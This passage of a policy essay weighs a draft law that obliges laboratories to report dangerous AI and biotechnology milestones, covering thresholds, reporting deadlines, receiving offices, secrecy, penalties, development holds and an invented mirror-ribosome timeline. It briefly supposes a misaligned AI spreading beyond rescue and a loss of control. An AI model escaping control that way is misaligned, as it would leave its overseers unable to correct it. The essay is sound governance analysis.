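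Mehta also proposes a score that multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, both rated from 0 to 1. A model with an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.01 would get less than 1% of the maximum score for its compute. That may be right while the model is sealed inside a laboratory, but not after somebody connects it to other systems, so Mehta adds a minimum reach for highly capable models. A reporting duty should leave reach out altogether, because it is meant to catch the model before it spreads.

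A second option is to require a report when the estimated probability of catastrophe passes a stated level, but that probability is hard to establish. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory first proposed in Time in 2024, would let developers go on building general AI if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a figure borrowed from nuclear reactors. Establishing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control (3 divided by 0.00002). Nuclear engineers avoid this by combining the failure rates of parts that they can test separately, which nobody can yet do with an AI model.

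The third option relies on judgement, so it can catch dangers that nobody listed. But cautious lawyers will read it broadly and careless managers narrowly, so the wording matters. American law protects government contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such a danger would be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about the size and timing of the risks. She suggests considering a standard of "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The draft relies mainly on the list and uses reasonable grounds as a fallback.

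### Deadlines and recipients

Three days is enough time to write a one-page notice that names the milestone, the place and a contact. A longer first deadline would save little effort and could delay the warning by weeks, as when OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about a breach. The full report comes later because the laboratory needs time to repeat its measurements. The reporting period starts when staff first have grounds to report, because a company could otherwise postpone the report by prolonging its own investigation.

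Governments can move information much faster than this. The American CRITIC system, which dates from 1959, carries urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year it cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. A danger that is a year away rarely needs such speed, but the system's practice of sending each message to all its recipients at once is worth copying. It meant that no single official could hold a warning back, as Siman-Tov's superior did in Israel.

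According to Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a government body that receives reports needs information security, technical competence, the staff and legal authority to respond, and independence. Few existing bodies have all four. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and that CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, assess them. But neither has a mandate to collect compulsory reports, and the government redirected CAISI towards standards and innovation in 2025. Intelligence agencies keep secrets well, but they might want a dangerous capability for themselves.

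A single office could also notice when two laboratories had made the same advance, even if neither knew about the other's. OpenAI and Anthropic found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, within months of each other. An official who knew of both discoveries would have good reason to expect a third, perhaps by someone less willing to report it.

Such an office could itself become a danger. Mehta warns that a government might use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities, demand backdoors or punish firms that had fallen out of favour. A hostile government could also inherit a system its predecessors built in good faith. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how the data is used, an oversight board and an expiry date, which the draft adopts in clause 10. Reports would also leave out model weights and users' data, because officials can assess a warning without holding either permanently.

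### Secrecy

Full publication could reveal a dangerous method, but complete secrecy would leave other laboratories unaware of a danger in their own work. Kolt and colleagues propose that details of how a company builds its models go only to the government, while findings about dangers and safeguards also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Competitors would not see the company's name, although they could often guess it when only three or four companies could do the work.

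Warnings that are partly secret can confuse the people who are supposed to act on them. After the companies reported the cryptographic weaknesses, three American agencies jointly stated that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* recounts that one of the three, the National Security Agency, separately described "a significant threat". Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam explained that the statements concerned different questions, because attackers can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it years later. Under the draft, only the new office would issue public notices. Each notice should specify who needs to act, what they should do and by when.

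### Penalties and honest mistakes

A fine large enough to worry a company also encourages it to report trivia. If a report takes £20,000 of staff time and failing to report risks a £50 million fine, the company saves money on average by reporting anything with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of proving reportable. A £1 million fine would raise that threshold to 1 in 50, but a large developer could accept the occasional fine.

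Clause 8 is meant to avoid this by punishing concealment but not misjudgement. A company that decides against reporting keeps a dated note of its reasons, and the office may inspect a sample of these notes. If the danger later proves real, an honest note is a full defence. Lawyers would soon learn to write notes that justify almost any decision not to report, so inspectors would have to compare the notes with the test results.

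Kolt and colleagues want similar legal protection for developers that report, along with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest a deposit that developers get back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

Individual staff need a way to settle disagreements as well as protection from retaliation. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews an employee's technical objection, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends letting a representative argue the case so that the employee can remain anonymous. The draft's scientific panel could hear such appeals, though it would need more members to do so quickly.

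### From a finding to a pause

The conditional treaty set out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) is a clear attempt to tie a required action to a finding. Public AI safety institutes would test every model above a compute threshold at intervals during its development. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that its development paused. To be effective, the treaty would have to include both the United States and China.

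Scholefield and colleagues also want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose such a risk. This leaves open what happens when the institutes cannot tell, which may be the usual case. The draft would impose a temporary hold on the next dangerous step while officials find out, because the harm from a late response could be irreversible. Mehta points out that a central bank can rescue the financial system with emergency loans after its safeguards fail, but nobody could mount a similar rescue after a misaligned AI had spread.

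The hold discourages reporting, because people hesitate to make a report that stops their own work, much as countries hesitate to report an outbreak when others may respond with travel bans. The draft therefore stops only one step, and for only 120 days. A public fund could pay idle staff on terms fixed in advance, as the flood schemes do. For an AI company the step would have to be narrow, such as giving a model wider access to the company's research systems, because a four-month halt to a large training run could lose it its lead. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further inside a government project, letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once but requiring more senior approval for a longer halt.

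Officials can prepare other measures before any report arrives. In Mehta's scheme, "finders" report a danger, a government coordinator sorts the reports, and groups of "defenders" respond. Separate groups would handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and stolen models, each with a plan ready for steps such as isolating a network. Wasil and colleagues add regular drills, which would show whether the people named in a plan were still in their jobs.

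A warning doesn't help if the minister who receives it ignores it. The *Terrorism (Risk, Transparency and Accountability) Bill 2026* addresses this problem for terrorism in the Australian state of New South Wales. According to its long title, officials would record credible warnings, and a minister who received one would have to write a "warning accountability statement". The state parliament would receive annual reports on the warnings and be told of certain failures and delays by ministers. Mark Banasiak, a member of the upper house, gave notice of the bill in February 2026, but the parliament had not published its text by April.

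A minister could escape such a law by denying that a warning was credible, and officials could protect the minister by delivering bad news orally. The draft therefore requires the independent office to decide whether a warning is credible and to send its decision in writing. The minister could give a secret explanation to a small parliamentary committee. Ministers might still order dramatic measures mainly to protect themselves, so a decision to do nothing should also count as a proper response if the reasons are good.

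### One case, day by day

In this invented case, a university laboratory gets a mirror ribosome to work on 1 March 2028, and the step is on the public list. The worst-case assumption is that somebody could use the result to build a reproducing mirror cell exactly a year later. The last column shows what would happen if the actual warning time were only six months.

| Date | Day | What happens | Days left of a year | Days left of six months |
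|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The mirror ribosome works | 365 | 182 |
| 4 March | 3 | The laboratory sends a first notice and agrees not to put the ribosome into a cell | 362 | 179 |
| 31 March | 30 | The full report arrives | 335 | 152 |
| 15 May | 75 | Two outside teams finish checking the result at the laboratory | 290 | 107 |
| 30 May | 90 | The office confirms the danger | 275 | 92 |
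| 29 June | 120 | A national order bans the next step and public funders freeze related grants | 245 | 62 |
| 28 August | 180 | Suppliers must screen orders for mirror components | 185 | 2 |

With a full year's warning, about half the time remains when the last measure takes effect, and the government could use that time to persuade other countries to adopt the same rules. With six months' warning, the national order still comes in time, but the suppliers finish preparing two days before the danger becomes acute.

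Real officials would probably be slower. The WHO declared an emergency 138 days after it first announced Ebola in Guinea. If the office took that long after the first notice, it would decide on day 141 and the order would take effect on day 171. That would leave 194 days of a full year, but only 11 days of a six-month period.

The calendar also shows a flaw in the draft. Until 29 June, the hold binds only the laboratory that reported, so a rival could still take the step that the hold forbids. Banning that step for everyone from the start would fix this, but legislators would then have to justify a permanent ban before anyone had reported a milestone.

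### Why twelve months

The time needed to respond roughly justifies the twelve-month horizon. The slowest measure takes 180 days, and an estimate of the time remaining can easily be double the true figure, as happened in AI when the doubling time of task length fell from seven months to 3.6. A country that needs 180 days of actual notice should therefore ask for about 360. This reasoning does not show that twelve months is better than ten or fifteen.

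One month would be too short, because on day 30 the full report has only just arrived and the only measure in force is the laboratory's own hold. A month might be enough to disconnect a computer system, but not to write and enforce an order that binds other laboratories.

A ten-year horizon would give plenty of time to respond but would produce many more reports. Suppose that one of 1,000 research projects will eventually make a risk acute. Experts might be unable to rule out 20 of the projects when looking one year ahead, and 400 when looking ten years ahead. One report in 20 would then matter under the one-year horizon, compared with one in 400 under the ten-year horizon.

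A longer horizon is still better for slow preparations, because a year's notice may be enough for a rich company but far too little for a country. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch their systems to new cryptographic standards in less than seven months. Britain's timetable for the same change runs to 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

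Voluntary warnings can leave even less time. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August 2026 more than 100 companies told organisations they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets, and many of them cannot replace old equipment that quickly. Preparations on that scale have to begin years before a one-year duty would apply, based on the longer forecasts in national risk assessments.

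### Objections

Nobody can reliably forecast a breakthrough a year ahead, so the list of triggers spares the person reporting most of the forecasting. A laboratory director, for example, only has to know whether the ribosome works. The people who write the list still have to forecast, and they will get some of it wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that AI capabilities can surprise even the developers and may arrive in jumps. The duty would miss some of those jumps, so other safeguards should stay in place, but the warnings it could provide are still worth having.

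A legal duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from running rigorous ones, as Kolt and colleagues themselves acknowledge. The law can require tests on a fixed schedule, but a company could still choose easy tests. Under Mehta's proposal, developers would add up the hours experts had spent trying to make a model misbehave, and a low total would bring stricter controls. An hour with full access to the model would count five times as much as an hour through its public interface. That would discourage superficial testing, though it would still reward long hours more than good ideas. Clause 4 also helps, because a senior officer who must sign a statement every quarter has a personal reason to ask what the tests found.

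A warning could also speed up a race. Rivals who learn of a breakthrough know that it is possible and may work harder to match it, and a government that receives the report may want the capability itself. Similar pressure has already appeared in cryptography. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research. The companies argued in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy reduces the danger of a race, and an order that binds every domestic developer at once gives none of them an advantage over the others, but neither measure restrains a foreign rival. The draft does not fully answer this objection, although keeping governments uninformed would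 not stop a race either.

Repeated false alarms are easier to deal with, because most reports never need to reach the public. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 reports are real, and that a check passes 90% of the real ones and 10% of the rest. After one check, 116 reports remain, 18 of them real (16%). A second check of the same quality, done by another team, leaves about 26, 16 of them real (62%). The second check works this well only if the two teams make their mistakes independently. The two checks also reject about four of the 20 real reports, so the office should keep rejected reports and review them when new evidence arrives.

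A year is too short to negotiate a treaty, as the unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement shows. States would have to agree on the terms beforehand, so that a later report would only trigger them, as in the conditional treaty. They may refuse. One reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's summary pointed out that dominant countries are reluctant to give up an advantage, and that the United States had recently been less willing to bind itself. Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only to harm that has already happened, and they want incident reporting partly to build support. A few willing countries could start by sharing confirmed warnings only with countries that do the same, the rule Kolt and colleagues propose for developers.

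Finally, the public cannot check a secret warning. CNA reported that Britain's cyber agency vouched for the cryptographic discovery without giving specifics. A second government's support helps, but many people remember that American and British agencies were both wrong about Iraq's weapons. The draft's scientific panel should include at least one foreign member with full access to the evidence, and members should be free to publish a dissent that leaves out the dangerous details. People who also distrusted the panel would have to wait five years for the report, or longer if a court agreed to a delay.
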